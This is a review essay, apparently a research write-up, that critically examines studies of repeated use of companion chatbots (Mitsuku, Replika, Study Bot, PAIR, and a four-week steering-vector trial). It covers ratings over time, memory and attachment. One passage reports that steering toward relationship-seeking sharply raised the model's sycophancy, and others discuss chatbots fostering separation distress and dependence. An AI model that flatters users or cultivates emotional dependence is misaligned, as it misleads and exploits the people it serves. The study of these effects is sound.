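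**The choice to use a chatbot and to return.** Most experimenters assign people to a chatbot whether or not they want one. To find out what difference this makes, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Two of their experiments included a five-minute conversation, and they analyzed ratings from 944 people across the two. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

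People rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable than a human only if they had chosen the AI. Another language model rated the AI's replies to these people as no more empathetic than its replies to the others, so the difference seems to come from how people perceived the replies.

People who use companion chatbots have chosen to, so an experiment that assigns a chatbot to everyone will probably underestimate how much those users like it and overestimate how many other people would ever open the app again. It would also be a mistake to treat existing users' first session with a new chatbot as a fresh start. Hwang and colleagues found that people's opinions of their own companions strongly predicted their opinions of the unfamiliar Study Bot. Their responses to the two chatbots became more alike only from the third week.

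**Reactions to loss.** When a one-session experiment ends, the participant loses a conversation partner they have known for only a few minutes. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to continue talking, but wanting to continue a short chat is very different from feeling distress at separation. One-session experiments almost certainly underestimate attachment and emotional dependence. A company that tested for dependence only in single sessions could find almost none, even if its chatbot caused a lot of it later.

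### Do first impressions decide who comes back?

A defender of one-session experiments could argue that first impressions matter most, because someone who dislikes the first conversation won't have a second. In the Verasight poll, one adult in ten had used a companion app only once.

Some evidence suggests that a first conversation affects what people want next. In a study by Shi and colleagues, 70.1% of participants who had talked to an AI for five minutes said they would choose an AI for their next emotional conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect held for people who had originally wanted a human. *The Effect of Trust and its Antecedents on Robot Acceptance* (2023), a study of 239 people, found that those with a good first impression of a robot were more likely to intend to use one, but only if they also found it trustworthy.

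But these are intentions stated in a questionnaire, and people did not have to act on them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that answers given immediately after a conversation may not last, which is partly why they ran the 28-day study. That study also found a shift towards AI, but it too relied on people's stated preferences. To find out whether first impressions determine who returns, researchers would need to record people's ratings of a first conversation, stop paying the participants, and see who opens the app the following week.

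If people who like their first conversation with a chatbot are more likely to keep using it, then long-term users are a selected group, and the average first impression is a poor guide to what they think. Suppose ten people try a chatbot. Five rate the first conversation 80 out of 100 and five rate it 40, for an average of 60. Only the first five keep using it, and after a month they rate it 70. A researcher who compared that 70 with the first-session average would conclude that ratings had risen by ten points, when the ratings of everyone who stayed had fallen by ten.

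First sessions may be more reliable for comparing two designs than for predicting how much people will like either of them. In *The persistence of first impressions* (2021), 49 people played a geography game with a robot three times, three to ten days apart. Their ratings of its competence settled quickly, while their sense of it as a threat fluctuated most. Differences between more and less human-like robots persisted throughout. If chatbots are similar, a design that is rated higher in the first session should usually still be ahead in the third. Warmth could be an exception, since hearing sympathy in the same few phrases every evening might become irritating sooner than hearing plain facts would.

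## Studies that bring the same people back for several sessions

When researchers supply the chatbot, they can track everyone's impressions from the first conversation on, including those of people who would not have chosen to use it again. In the best-known early study of a chatbot meant for friendship, people's opinion of it fell from one conversation to the next. Later studies mostly haven't found a steady decline, which improvements in the chatbots may only partly explain.

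### Two scripted characters

In 2005, Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard published a study in which 101 people used an exercise programme every day for a month. Some got advice from Laura, an animated character that made small talk, expressed sympathy and mentioned earlier conversations. Others got a version of Laura that talked only about exercise. After four weeks, people with the sociable version liked, trusted and respected it more, and were keener to continue working with it. This suggests that a sociable script could keep its advantage for four weeks, but it doesn't show whether anyone's liking rose or fell during the month, because it compares two groups at the same point.

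Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University studied whether people could become friends with the chatbot Mitsuku. They asked 118 people to chat with it and gave them no other task. Participants talked to it for at least five minutes every three days, seven times in all, and filled in a questionnaire after each conversation. The researchers chose the chatbot and the schedule. Mitsuku was among the best social chatbots of its day and had repeatedly won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most human-like program. Even so, ratings of attraction, intimacy, self-disclosure, empathy and conversation quality fell as the study went on, and participants reported little feeling of friendship.

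In *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019), the two researchers described what had gone wrong. Participants enjoyed meeting Mitsuku and were impressed by how much it knew. Then they noticed that it repeated itself, barely remembered earlier chats and sometimes gave incomprehensible or inappropriate answers. It also kept reminding them that it was a robot. Much of this happens because scripted chatbots choose from replies that someone wrote in advance, so they give everyone much the same answers and eventually run out of new ones. The example of humour in *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other*, the analysis of the Mitsuku transcripts, is a reply asking someone who is going for a break whether they have tried looking in a bone, a joke that probably works only once.

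The transcripts complicate this explanation a little. The researchers coded all seven conversations from each of 60 participants, 420 in total, and found that Mitsuku gave inappropriate answers about as often at the end as at the start, even though people's opinions of it fell. Perhaps they forgave the mistakes at first because talking to a chatbot was new. But the share of Mitsuku's remarks that disclosed something about itself also fell, from 28% in the first conversation to 20% in the seventh, so participants may have been reacting partly to that change.

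Participants' own disclosure is harder to interpret. In questionnaires, they reported disclosing less over time, but coders found no significant change in what they wrote. The coders measured disclosure as a share of each person's remarks, so someone who wrote half as much but kept the same proportion of personal remarks would count as unchanged, despite disclosing half as much in total. The evidence that people felt they were opening up less is stronger than the evidence that their messages became less personal.

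Language may also have mattered. Five in six of the people whose transcripts the researchers coded were Dutch, and Mitsuku spoke only English. Small talk takes more effort in a second language, and participants had little reason to keep making it.

### A small rise with Replika

Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues (2021) found a different pattern in *Connect With Me*, a study from the same period. They asked people in Germany to use Replika for at least five minutes a day for two weeks in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. They recruited participants through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media, and offered course credit or entry in a raffle for shopping vouchers. Participants rated their closeness to Replika every day with the seven drawings of overlapping circles.

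Average closeness rose from 1.82 on the first day to 2.31 on the last, with nearly all of the increase in the first three days. Over the same two weeks, daily use fell from about 18.5 minutes to 8.5, and most of that drop also came early. Daily use alone would have suggested that people were losing interest, even though on average they reported feeling closer to the app.

Neither conclusion is very secure. At a score of 2.31 out of 7, the circles still barely overlap. The average started at 1.82 on a scale whose lowest score is 1, so it could not fall much, whereas participants' early enthusiasm for Mitsuku left plenty of room for disappointment. The test of the change in closeness used only 24 people. The full sample of 58 included only people who had completed all three weekly questionnaires, so it leaves out anyone who got bored and quit.

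The study also gives a little evidence against the idea that closeness depends on increasingly intimate disclosure. Participants rated each day's conversation from 1 (small talk) to 5 (innermost thoughts). These ratings averaged about 2 and showed no reliable change over the two weeks, while closeness rose. People whose conversations were more personal felt more connected to Replika at the end (a correlation of 0.59), and the correlation between time spent talking and connection was weaker (0.39). People whose conversations were more personal also tended to see Replika as more human-like, but longer use wasn't reliably related to seeing it that way. However, people may talk about personal things because they already feel connected.

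### A new chatbot for people who already had a companion

The participants in both studies were mostly unfamiliar with the kind of chatbot they used. Hwang and colleagues instead recruited people who already used Replika or Character.AI, and checked this by asking for chat records and a screenshot of the companion's avatar. Their Study Bot ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, with a short instruction to be an AI companion, listen, and keep its replies under 150 words. It had no avatar or invented personality. From the second session on, the software gave it the person's earlier conversations.

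Participants earned $6.50 for each weekly conversation and its questionnaire. There were 110 participants in the first week, 95 in the second, 91 in the third and 84 in the fourth. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales, alongside the ratings companion users gave their own companions before the study.

| Measure | Own companion | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
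| Attachment | 4.84 | 4.63 | 4.17 | 4.54 | 4.65 |
| Intelligence | 5.78 | 5.55 | 4.75 | 5.07 | 5.30 |
| Anthropomorphism | 4.35 | 4.34 | 3.82 | 4.08 | 4.16 |
| Intimacy of disclosure | 4.66 | 3.81 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| How irreplaceable it is | 3.98 | 3.23 | 3.04 | 3.28 | 3.37 |
| Distress if use stopped | 3.50 | 2.92 | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.94 |

In the first week, people rated Study Bot almost as highly as their own companion chatbots on many measures. In the second week, the gap widened significantly on 16 of the 22 measures. It then narrowed, and by the fourth week most of the differences were no longer significant. Hwang and colleagues conclude that people can develop the kind of companionship they have with their own chatbot in as few as four conversations.

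That conclusion depends heavily on the dip. Attachment was 4.63 in the first week and 4.65 in the fourth, and people saw Study Bot as slightly less intelligent and less human-like at the end than at the beginning. If the researchers had collected data only in weeks one and four, they would have found hardly any growth. The findings that need explaining are the high ratings people gave a plain chatbot after one conversation, and the drop and recovery that followed.

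### A relationship or a habit?

People may have given high early ratings because they carried over habits from their existing companions. Someone who confides in Replika every night may treat a new chatbot the same way without thinking about it. This explanation fits the finding that people's opinions of the new chatbot and their existing companion were strongly linked on every measure.

If people were coming to judge Study Bot by their experience with it, their opinion of the old companion should have mattered less each week. Hwang and colleagues tested this and found no reliable change over the month for attachment, engagement or agency (how capable of thinking and acting the chatbot seemed), though with about 100 people they could have missed a small change. The correlation may also arise because some people rate everything highly or warm to chatbots in general. These data can't distinguish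 such temperament from habit, and neither explanation requires people to have formed a new relationship with Study Bot.

The measures that best distinguish a bond with one particular partner also lagged behind. In week four, people still considered Study Bot much easier to replace than their own companions. Their expected distress at losing it stayed at 2.9 throughout. These results would fit people feeling comfortable with Study Bot but being able to swap it easily for another chatbot.

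The best evidence that a relationship was developing is that people said their disclosures became more intimate. This measure rose in both of the last two weeks and ended higher than it began. The estimated gap between Study Bot and people's own companions narrowed from 0.96 points to 0.54, but the paper oddly classifies the measure as one that diverged over time. Social penetration theory would predict the rise in intimacy. Habit alone doesn't explain it, since people who were already used to confiding in a companion should have done so from the first week.

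Dropout could also have raised the later averages, because people who were less engaged with Study Bot were more likely to leave, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole recovery. The number of participants fell by only four between weeks two and three. Even if all four had given the lowest possible rating for attachment, losing them would have raised the average from 4.17 to only about 4.31, and the actual average was 4.54. This calculation assumes that nobody skipped a week and came back. But the average age rose from 33.9 to 36.6 between those two weeks, more than the loss of four people could explain, which suggests that some people did skip a week or that the figures contain an error.

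Hwang and colleagues also fitted U-shaped curves to the ratings and estimated that most remaining differences would disappear after two to four more sessions. There is little reason to trust this forecast, because a U-shaped curve keeps rising once it has turned. Extended a few weeks further, it would imply that people would soon prefer Study Bot to the companions they had chosen. People's ratings could just as well have levelled off where they started.

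Habit or temperament probably explains most of the level of the ratings, though intimacy may also have grown modestly. A comparison group of people with no companion of their own would have helped a lot. If their ratings started low and rose over four weeks, that would be much better evidence that a relationship was forming.

### Seeming alive without seeming human

Repeated conversations could also change what people think of AI in general. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students in Singapore. For five evenings, participants talked to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) as a friend for about five minutes at a time, after pasting in a standard instruction that made it friendly. For another five evenings, they kept a journal. About half chatted first and the rest journaled first. The researchers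 recruited 86 people but analysed only 52, because 13 had missed the briefing, 15 hadn't followed the instructions and six had withdrawn.

After the week of chatting, participants rated AI's empathy at 67.8 out of 100, compared with 51.6 after the week of journaling. They also rated it somewhat more lifelike, at 3.28 compared with 3.00 on a five-point scale. But liking, trust, general attitudes to AI and dependence on it were nearly the same after either week.

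Ho and colleagues also found no significant difference in how human-like AI seemed, and suggest that users may see chatbots as living things of a separate, non-human kind. The evidence for this is thin, because ratings of lifelikeness were 0.28 points higher after chatting and ratings of human-likeness were 0.22 points higher. The first difference was statistically significant and the second narrowly missed the threshold, which is a poor reason to think that only one perception changed.

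The study also doesn't show that perceptions developed over five days. Participants answered the questionnaire only at the end of each week, so their sense that ChatGPT was empathetic might have been just as strong after the first five minutes. The order of the weeks is another problem, because people who chatted first then rated AI after a week of journaling, when they could still remember the friendly ChatGPT. That would tend to make the difference between the weeks look smaller than it was.

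### Learning to talk to a chatbot

People also get better at using a chatbot, and this can affect their ratings even if they feel no closer to it. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people a companion called PAIR for two weeks. When something happened that affected them, participants told PAIR about it by voice or text, and it responded with questions, sympathy and advice. They rated their feelings before and after. They completed 1,093 sessions in all, or about four per person per day.

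Participants rated the conversations as more helpful as the two weeks went on, while their messages got shorter. The number of sessions showed no clear trend. Shorter messages could mean that people had learned which details PAIR needed, or that PAIR already had the background, so a message like "my manager did it again" was enough. People may also have been making less effort, though that fits less well with the rising helpfulness ratings. The researchers had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of users' learning from the effect of the chatbot's growing store of information about them.

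Message length can be a poor guide to how much people like a chatbot. In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*, Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2022) had 34 people use three scripted stress-tracking chatbots for four days each. The chatbots asked the same questions in styles meant to seem extraverted, average or introverted. Most people preferred the extraverted chatbot but wrote more words to the introverted one. The chatbot meant to seem introverted didn't come across that way even after four days, which suggests that designers can't assume users will perceive the personality they intended.

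How accurately PAIR judged people's emotions was also barely related to whether they felt understood. Quan and colleagues measured this accuracy by comparing PAIR's estimates with participants' own ratings of how pleasant, intense and controllable each feeling was. In interviews, participants said they felt understood when PAIR explored the situation and acknowledged how they felt.

Memory seems to have mattered more. Participants found PAIR more personal when it remembered their experiences, and complained when it repeated advice or forgot a correction. Forgetting a correction may be worse than having no memory, since the user has taken the trouble to explain something and it made no difference. According to van Zundert, people who used Mitsuku liked its occasional references to earlier chats.

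Some longer studies also suggest that remembering the user helps. Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks had 46 children aged eight to ten meet a robot five times over two months, and found that using memories of earlier sessions to personalise the conversation kept them interested for longer. *From speaking like a person to being personal* (2024) followed 179 people through repeated conversations with a chatbot that could personalise what it said and recommended. It measured trust, anthropomorphism, self-disclosure and whether people took the chatbot's advice, and emphasises that personalisation and repeated exposure worked together. If so, the effect of personalisation in a first conversation is a poor predictor of its effect in the fifth. But *Tailored to you* showed that memory doesn't reliably make people feel closer.

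### Do better chatbots explain the difference?

Language models fix much of what people disliked about Mitsuku. They can respond sensibly to almost anything without recycling a fixed set of replies, and they can draw on earlier conversations if the software supplies them. This probably affects how quickly people get bored, but the studies don't consistently show people tiring of older chatbots and staying interested in newer ones.

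| Chatbot | Type | Participants | Contact | Ratings over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | Scripted | 101 | Daily for a month | Sociable version still ahead after four weeks |
| Mitsuku | Scripted | 118 | Seven conversations in three weeks | Fell |
| Replika in 2020 (Christoforakos and colleagues) | Companion app from before ChatGPT | 58, of whom 24 in the test of closeness | Daily for two weeks | Closeness rose slightly, then levelled off |
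| Study Bot (Hwang and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 110 at first, 84 at the end | Weekly for four weeks | Fell, then recovered |
| PAIR (Quan and colleagues) | Language model | 19 | About four sessions a day for two weeks | Helpfulness rose |

Replika users reported slightly more closeness in 2020, and in interviews from around that time, users also described growing attachment. But Study Bot's ratings fell in the second week, even though it ran on a far better language model than any available in 2020. Its perceived intelligence dropped by 0.8 points, the same week it began to receive people's earlier conversations. PAIR's users also still complained of repetition. A good language model may delay or soften boredom, but these studies give no reason to think it prevents it.

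The studies also differed in what the chatbot was for. Laura gave exercise advice and PAIR helped people deal with upsetting events, so people could still find them useful after the novelty wore off. Mitsuku offered only conversation. Quan and colleagues asked about helpfulness, whereas Croes and Antheunis asked about attraction and intimacy, and someone could find a chatbot more helpful every week while liking it less. If Quan and colleagues had asked whether people saw PAIR as a friend, they might have found a decline too.

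The participants also differed. Hwang and colleagues' participants had already chosen to use a companion chatbot and were still using it. In the Mitsuku study, most of the people whose transcripts the researchers coded had used chatbots mainly for customer service, and nobody was selected for wanting a chatbot friend. If students like them had used Study Bot, their ratings might well have kept falling after week two.

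Expectations have probably changed too. In 2019, people were surprised that they could hold a conversation with Mitsuku, so novelty may have raised their first ratings and then worn off. By 2025, many people had used ChatGPT for years and were used to fluent chatbots. Their ratings could have stayed flatter because there was less novelty to wear off. If so, improvements in chatbots mattered partly because they made first impressions less misleading.

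The amount of contact varied widely between studies. Mitsuku's users could complete their study with 35 minutes of conversation over three weeks. A PAIR participant, at the average rate, would have matched the Mitsuku study's number of sessions by the end of the second day. Perhaps Mitsuku's users stopped before any recovery could begin, although the chatbot followed a fixed script and had little new to offer them.

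None of these studies gave an old and a new chatbot to comparable people at the same time. A researcher could randomly assign newcomers to a scripted chatbot, a language model with memory or the same model without it, and give everyone the same schedule and questionnaire. If ratings fell only for the scripted chatbot, better language would be the likely reason the other ratings held up. If they also fell for the language model without memory, remembering the user would matter more than better language. If ratings fell by about the same amount in all three groups, the decline with Mitsuku probably had more to do with asking people to make small talk they didn't want than with the chatbot.

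## One conversation compared with four weeks of conversations

Kirk and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they compared versions of one modern chatbot instead of an old chatbot with a new one. For four weeks, people talked to versions that differed in friendliness and memory. In a second trial, other people talked to the same versions in a single session, so the researchers could check what a one-session experiment would have missed. Over the four weeks, the friendlier versions became a little less appealing, but people became sadder about parting from them. The evidence is stronger for the drop in appeal than for the increase in sadness.

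### The same chatbot in two trials

The researchers ran both trials in the UK between April and June 2025. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched each sample to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, and participants could not choose which version they used.

In the four-week trial, 2,028 people signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. People could miss one session a week, but 78.6% missed none. The one-session trial had 1,506 participants and took them 30 to 40 minutes each. About a month later, 1,303 of them (86.5%) answered a second questionnaire. They had no contact with the chatbot in between.

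Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, what people discussed with it, and whether it had memory. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, so the groups should still have been comparable at the end.

Some people discussed their own lives, choosing each day from 25 topics about health, work and relationships. Others debated UK policy, choosing from 25 issues, with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue in favour of whatever proposal was under discussion. The two groups therefore differed in the chatbot's role, as a listener or a debating partner, as well as in subject matter.

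### How a steering vector makes a chatbot friendlier

The usual way to make a chatbot warmer is to write that into its instructions, but users can undo this by asking it to behave differently. When simulated users asked chatbots that relied on instructions to be less friendly, the chatbots' relationship-seeking fell by about four points on a ten-point scale. If participants had made such requests, the different versions would have become much more alike. Kirk and colleagues therefore altered the model's internal calculations.

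A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer, in this case layer 31. This slightly changes the input to later layers and makes the model more likely to write a particular kind of reply.

To find the right numbers, the researchers had other language models write thousands of example conversations in which the same message got two replies, one relationship-seeking and one impersonal. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more probable and the impersonal one less so, and subtracting it did the opposite. They left the rest of the model alone. A multiplier, written λ (lambda), sets the strength:

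new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The trials set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the chatbot is ordinary Llama. At 0.5 it gets half the vector and at 1 it gets all of it, while negative values push it away from relationship-seeking. Most of the results compare people who got a positive setting (relationship-seeking) with people who got a negative one (relationship-avoiding), so these comparisons don't show how a relationship-seeking chatbot differs from ordinary Llama.

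A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that steering changed how warm, sociable and human-like the chatbot seemed, while its replies stayed coherent. The steering vector also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but the relationship-seeking versions probably still agreed with people more, which may explain some of their appeal.

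### How the lead in liking shrank

The relationship-seeking versions were more appealing at first, leading the relationship-avoiding versions by about 11 points out of 100 on a slider from "boring" to "engaging". Their ratings then drifted down while those of the relationship-avoiding versions drifted up, by 0.17 and 0.19 points per conversation. This narrowed the gap by about 6.8 points between the first conversation and the twentieth, leaving a lead of about 4 points.

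Nobody would notice a change of a fifth of a point from one day to the next, and a one-session experiment couldn't detect it. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the friendlier chatbot's shrinking lead can't be due to people more inclined to be fond of a chatbot having chosen it.

Habituation is the obvious explanation for the decline, but it doesn't explain why people warmed to the relationship-avoiding versions. Perhaps they found those versions curt at first and later came to appreciate short, direct answers. Or people may have gotten used to whichever version they had. Each person knew only one, so after two weeks it may have seemed normal, whether it was very warm or cool. In that case their ratings would converge even if they enjoyed the conversations as much as before.

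Engagement was highest when relationship-seeking was moderate (λ = 0.5) and lower at full strength (λ = 1). The moderate setting also produced the most attachment, the strongest impression of the chatbot as a friend, and the most interest in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort some people feel at robots that look almost human. At full strength, the chatbot may have shown more emotion, or claimed more experiences, than people would accept from a machine. The preliminary study makes incoherent replies a less likely explanation.

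The main comparisons average the results for λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, so they understate the largest effect on this curve.

### Did people want the chatbot more while liking it less?

The trial's central claim is that wanting the chatbot diverged from liking it, as in the theory of addiction that partly inspired the trial. Every Friday, participants rated their separation distress, their reliance on the chatbot, their comfort with self-disclosure and how well they felt it understood them. With the relationship-seeking versions, separation distress grew over the month even though people felt less understood. The effects of emotional conversations also grew. People who discussed their own lives relied on the chatbot more than people who debated policy, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in comfort with self-disclosure grew from 4.2 points to 9.3.

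Separation distress rose mainly in the last week, which makes the rise hard to interpret. People were asked whether they felt sad that their conversations were finished "this week". On the first three Fridays, they knew they would be back on Monday, but on the fourth, the conversations were ending altogether. They may have been just as attached in week two, with no reason to feel sad yet. The ending can't fully explain the rise, since it came for everyone and distress still depended on the version. But it weakens the claim that attachment built up steadily over the month.

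Kirk and colleagues also looked for the pattern in individuals. They fitted one line to each person's liking and engagingness ratings and another to their separation distress, then sorted people by whether each line went up or down.

| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

For 23.0% of people, wanting rose as liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of "dependency formation". That is a strong label. Summing the table's figures shows that liking fell for 41.1% of people and distress rose for 68.2%. If the two changes were unrelated, 28% of people (0.411 × 0.682) would have shown both by chance. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting mostly moved together.

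The sorting is also crude because it doesn't account for how steep the lines were. Someone whose liking fell by one point over the month counts the same as someone whose liking fell sharply. The statistical method also pulls each person's line towards the group average. Distress rose on average, so someone whose own answers hardly changed would probably count as having rising distress.

The random assignment provides better evidence. The pattern appeared in about four more people per hundred (one in 23) among those given a relationship-seeking chatbot than among those given a relationship-avoiding one. Emotional topics had an effect of the same size. Having both, compared with having neither, added about nine people per hundred (one in 11). The analysis was exploratory and used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, the results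 suggest that a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics together made the pattern more common.

Sadness on a Friday may not count as wanting, in the sense of a drive to seek more. Participants in this trial had a fixed schedule and fixed pay, so they couldn't come back more often even if they wanted to. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) covers a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but that the evidence does not show true attachment or a behavioural addiction. The results from Kirk and colleagues fit that description. Kirk and colleagues also point out that the addiction analogy fails in one respect, because a larger dose usually makes dependence worse, whereas their strongest dose put people off.

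Some groups scored higher than others, including lonelier people, heavy users of AI, religious people and people from ethnic minorities. The researchers describe these groups as more susceptible. But in 104 tests, they found no reliable sign that combining a relationship-seeking chatbot with emotional topics affected any group more than another. Lonelier people may rate any chatbot more highly without being easier to influence.

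### Saying goodbye after one session and after twenty

At the end of the four-week trial, 44% of people chose to say goodbye to the chatbot. Comparing this with the one-session trial, Kirk and colleagues report that people were "twice as likely" to say goodbye after a month. But they base this on an odds ratio of 2.02, which is a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities.

About 28% of people said goodbye after one session and 44% after a month, so a goodbye was roughly 1.6 times as likely after a month. The 28% is calculated from odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of a goodbye after a month were 0.44 / 0.56, or 0.79. Dividing by 2.02 gives odds of 0.39 after one session, and dividing those odds by one plus themselves gives a probability of 0.39 / 1.39, or 0.28. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the one-session figure could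 be anywhere from 25% to 31%.

More than half of the goodbyes after a month might have happened after a single session anyway, out of politeness or curiosity. The rest could reflect attachment, but people weren't randomly assigned to the two trials. Someone who signs up for four weeks of daily conversations may be more conscientious, or more interested in AI, than someone who signs up for one session. Dropout is a smaller concern, because even if none of the 176 people who left the four-week trial would have said goodbye, the rate would still have been about 40%.

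The comparison between versions avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to them. After four weeks, the goodbye rate depended on how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, but after one session it didn't. The four-week rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking versions but was also raised at the coldest setting, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions didn't differ significantly on average. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. Perhaps some of them had hoped it would be nicer to them at the end.

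### Effects that appeared only after repeated use

Three other effects appeared in the four-week trial but not in the one-session trial. The table gives differences on 100-point scales.

| Effect | One session | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking on plans to seek AI companionship | +1.3 (not significant) | +5.8 |
| Emotional topics on plans to seek AI companionship | +2.7 (not significant) | +7.5 |
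| Relationship-seeking on belief that AI is conscious | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The researchers conclude that these changes need repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the two trials also differed in when people answered. People in the four-week trial answered on the last day, just after talking to the chatbot, while those in the one-session trial answered these questions a month after their only session. A single session might have changed their minds briefly, and the change might have worn off before they answered. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to question some one-session participants immediately after the session, or some four-week participants a month after they had stopped.

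The effects after four weeks are real differences between randomly assigned groups, whatever explains the missing effects. People who reported more separation distress were also more interested in finding AI companionship later. The researchers suggest that using a companion chatbot could make people want AI companionship more, and so use it more. But the link between distress and interest is only a correlation, and people who already wanted an AI companion might have scored higher on both.

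### A friend by the end of the first week

The largest effects were on how people saw the chatbot. On the slider from tool to friend, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 14.5 points closer to "friend" than the relationship-avoiding ones, although the average across all versions was still nearer to "tool". Emotional topics added 5.7 points. These differences were present at the end of the first week and didn't reliably change afterwards.

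Researchers first asked participants whether the chatbot seemed like a friend or a tool in the first week, after five conversations, so that impression could have formed as early as the first conversation. It probably settled well before participants' liking for the chatbot did. For this measure, a short study might have given the same answer as a long one.

The trial's questions about consciousness covered AI assistants in general, not just the chatbot people had used. After four weeks, people with relationship-seeking versions rated AI assistants 11.0 points higher than the other group did on seeming conscious, and 4.9 points higher on a combined measure of actually being conscious and having feelings. Most people in both groups still thought AI assistants aren't conscious.

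The researchers asked these questions only at the end, so the 4.9-point gap may exist partly because the relationship-avoiding versions made people more sceptical. Belief rose in roughly a straight line with λ, and ordinary Llama is at the midpoint of the range, which suggests that the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions each contributed about half of the gap. Compared with an ordinary chatbot, a relationship-seeking one may have raised belief in AI consciousness by two or three points. That is a small shift, though it followed a few hours of conversation with a chatbot people hadn't chosen.

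### Why memory made so little difference

Participants easily noticed the chatbot's memory, which made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (by 3.0 points) and AI in general seem slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points). Memory had no detectable effect on how appealing participants found the chatbot or on their health.

One reason may be that a friendly chatbot can seem to remember people when it doesn't. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with relationship-seeking versions rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with relationship-avoiding versions did. People may not notice that a chatbot has forgotten last week's conversation when it responds warmly to what they have just said.

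*Tailored to you* reports a second randomised test, run by researchers at Google DeepMind. They paid people recruited through Prolific to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for some participants, a profile based on a long questionnaire for others, and neither for the rest. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the researchers analysed data from 992.

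Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose in all three groups, as closeness did, and memory didn't speed up any of these increases. It also didn't change how deep or intimate people said their conversations were. When the researchers counted personal disclosures in people's messages, the number grew faster with memory, but the average difference (3.3 against 3.0) narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. People may have told the chatbot a little more without noticing, but the evidence is weak.

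The same trial shows that a test of memory can easily measure other effects. After the first session, people in the memory group were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, although it had nothing to remember yet. The researchers suspect this was because it had been instructed to personalise its replies. Clumsy personalisation could have hidden some of the benefit of memory.

*Not Forgotten* (2026), a small robot study, found a larger effect of memory. Its 43 participants compared a robot head called Kim with and without a memory of earlier encounters. They rated the version with memory as warmer and more trustworthy, by a little over half a standard deviation on each. Overall, 27 preferred that version and 16 preferred the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Memory may stand out more when people can compare versions with and without it. Participants in the two chatbot trials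 met only one version.

Two large trials with null results are fairly good evidence that adding memory doesn't do much in the first few weeks. Memory could still matter later, because after a year of conversations there would be much more for a companion chatbot to remember.

### Better mood, but no better health

Accounting for how they felt beforehand, people felt 2.5 points better on average after talking to the relationship-seeking versions than after talking to the relationship-avoiding ones. This benefit also faded, with mood after the relationship-seeking conversations falling by 0.12 points per session, or about 2.3 points from the first conversation to the last. Mood after the relationship-avoiding conversations fell by 0.04 points per session, which could easily be chance. In the week-long study with Jessie, the relief from loneliness was also largest on the first day.

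To test for lasting effects, Kirk and colleagues combined the health questionnaires into two scores, one mostly reflecting depression, anxiety and well-being, and the other mostly loneliness and social contact. After four weeks, relationship-seeking made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way) and no clear difference to social health (0.04, with a margin of 0.06). These margins are narrow enough that a large benefit or harm is unlikely. A friendly chatbot did people no more good than an unfriendly one, but because both groups used a chatbot, the trial leaves open whether either was better than none.

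Unexpectedly, people who spent the month discussing their own lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group looked about the same and the political group looked better. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe emotional conversations as an opportunity cost, since they did no harm but took time that could have been better spent.

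This interpretation depends on a comparison between trials, where the groups weren't randomised. The reported numbers also appear to contain an error. The benefit of political conversations is given as 0.09 with a range from 0.08 to 0.25, but the estimate should be near the middle of its range. Timing could be a more ordinary explanation for the gap between topics. People completed the final health questionnaires after their last conversation, and those who had just discussed a personal problem may have been more aware of their troubles than those who had just argued about the NHS. Writing about the same problems in a diary for a month might have had the same effect, but the trial had no group that did this.

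These findings also come from members of the general population who picked from a set list of topics and talked to a model much smaller than today's leading ones. A better model might be less repetitive and keep its appeal for longer. Someone who opens Replika because they can't sleep might benefit more than a paid participant, or might come to depend on it more.

### What this means for training on first impressions

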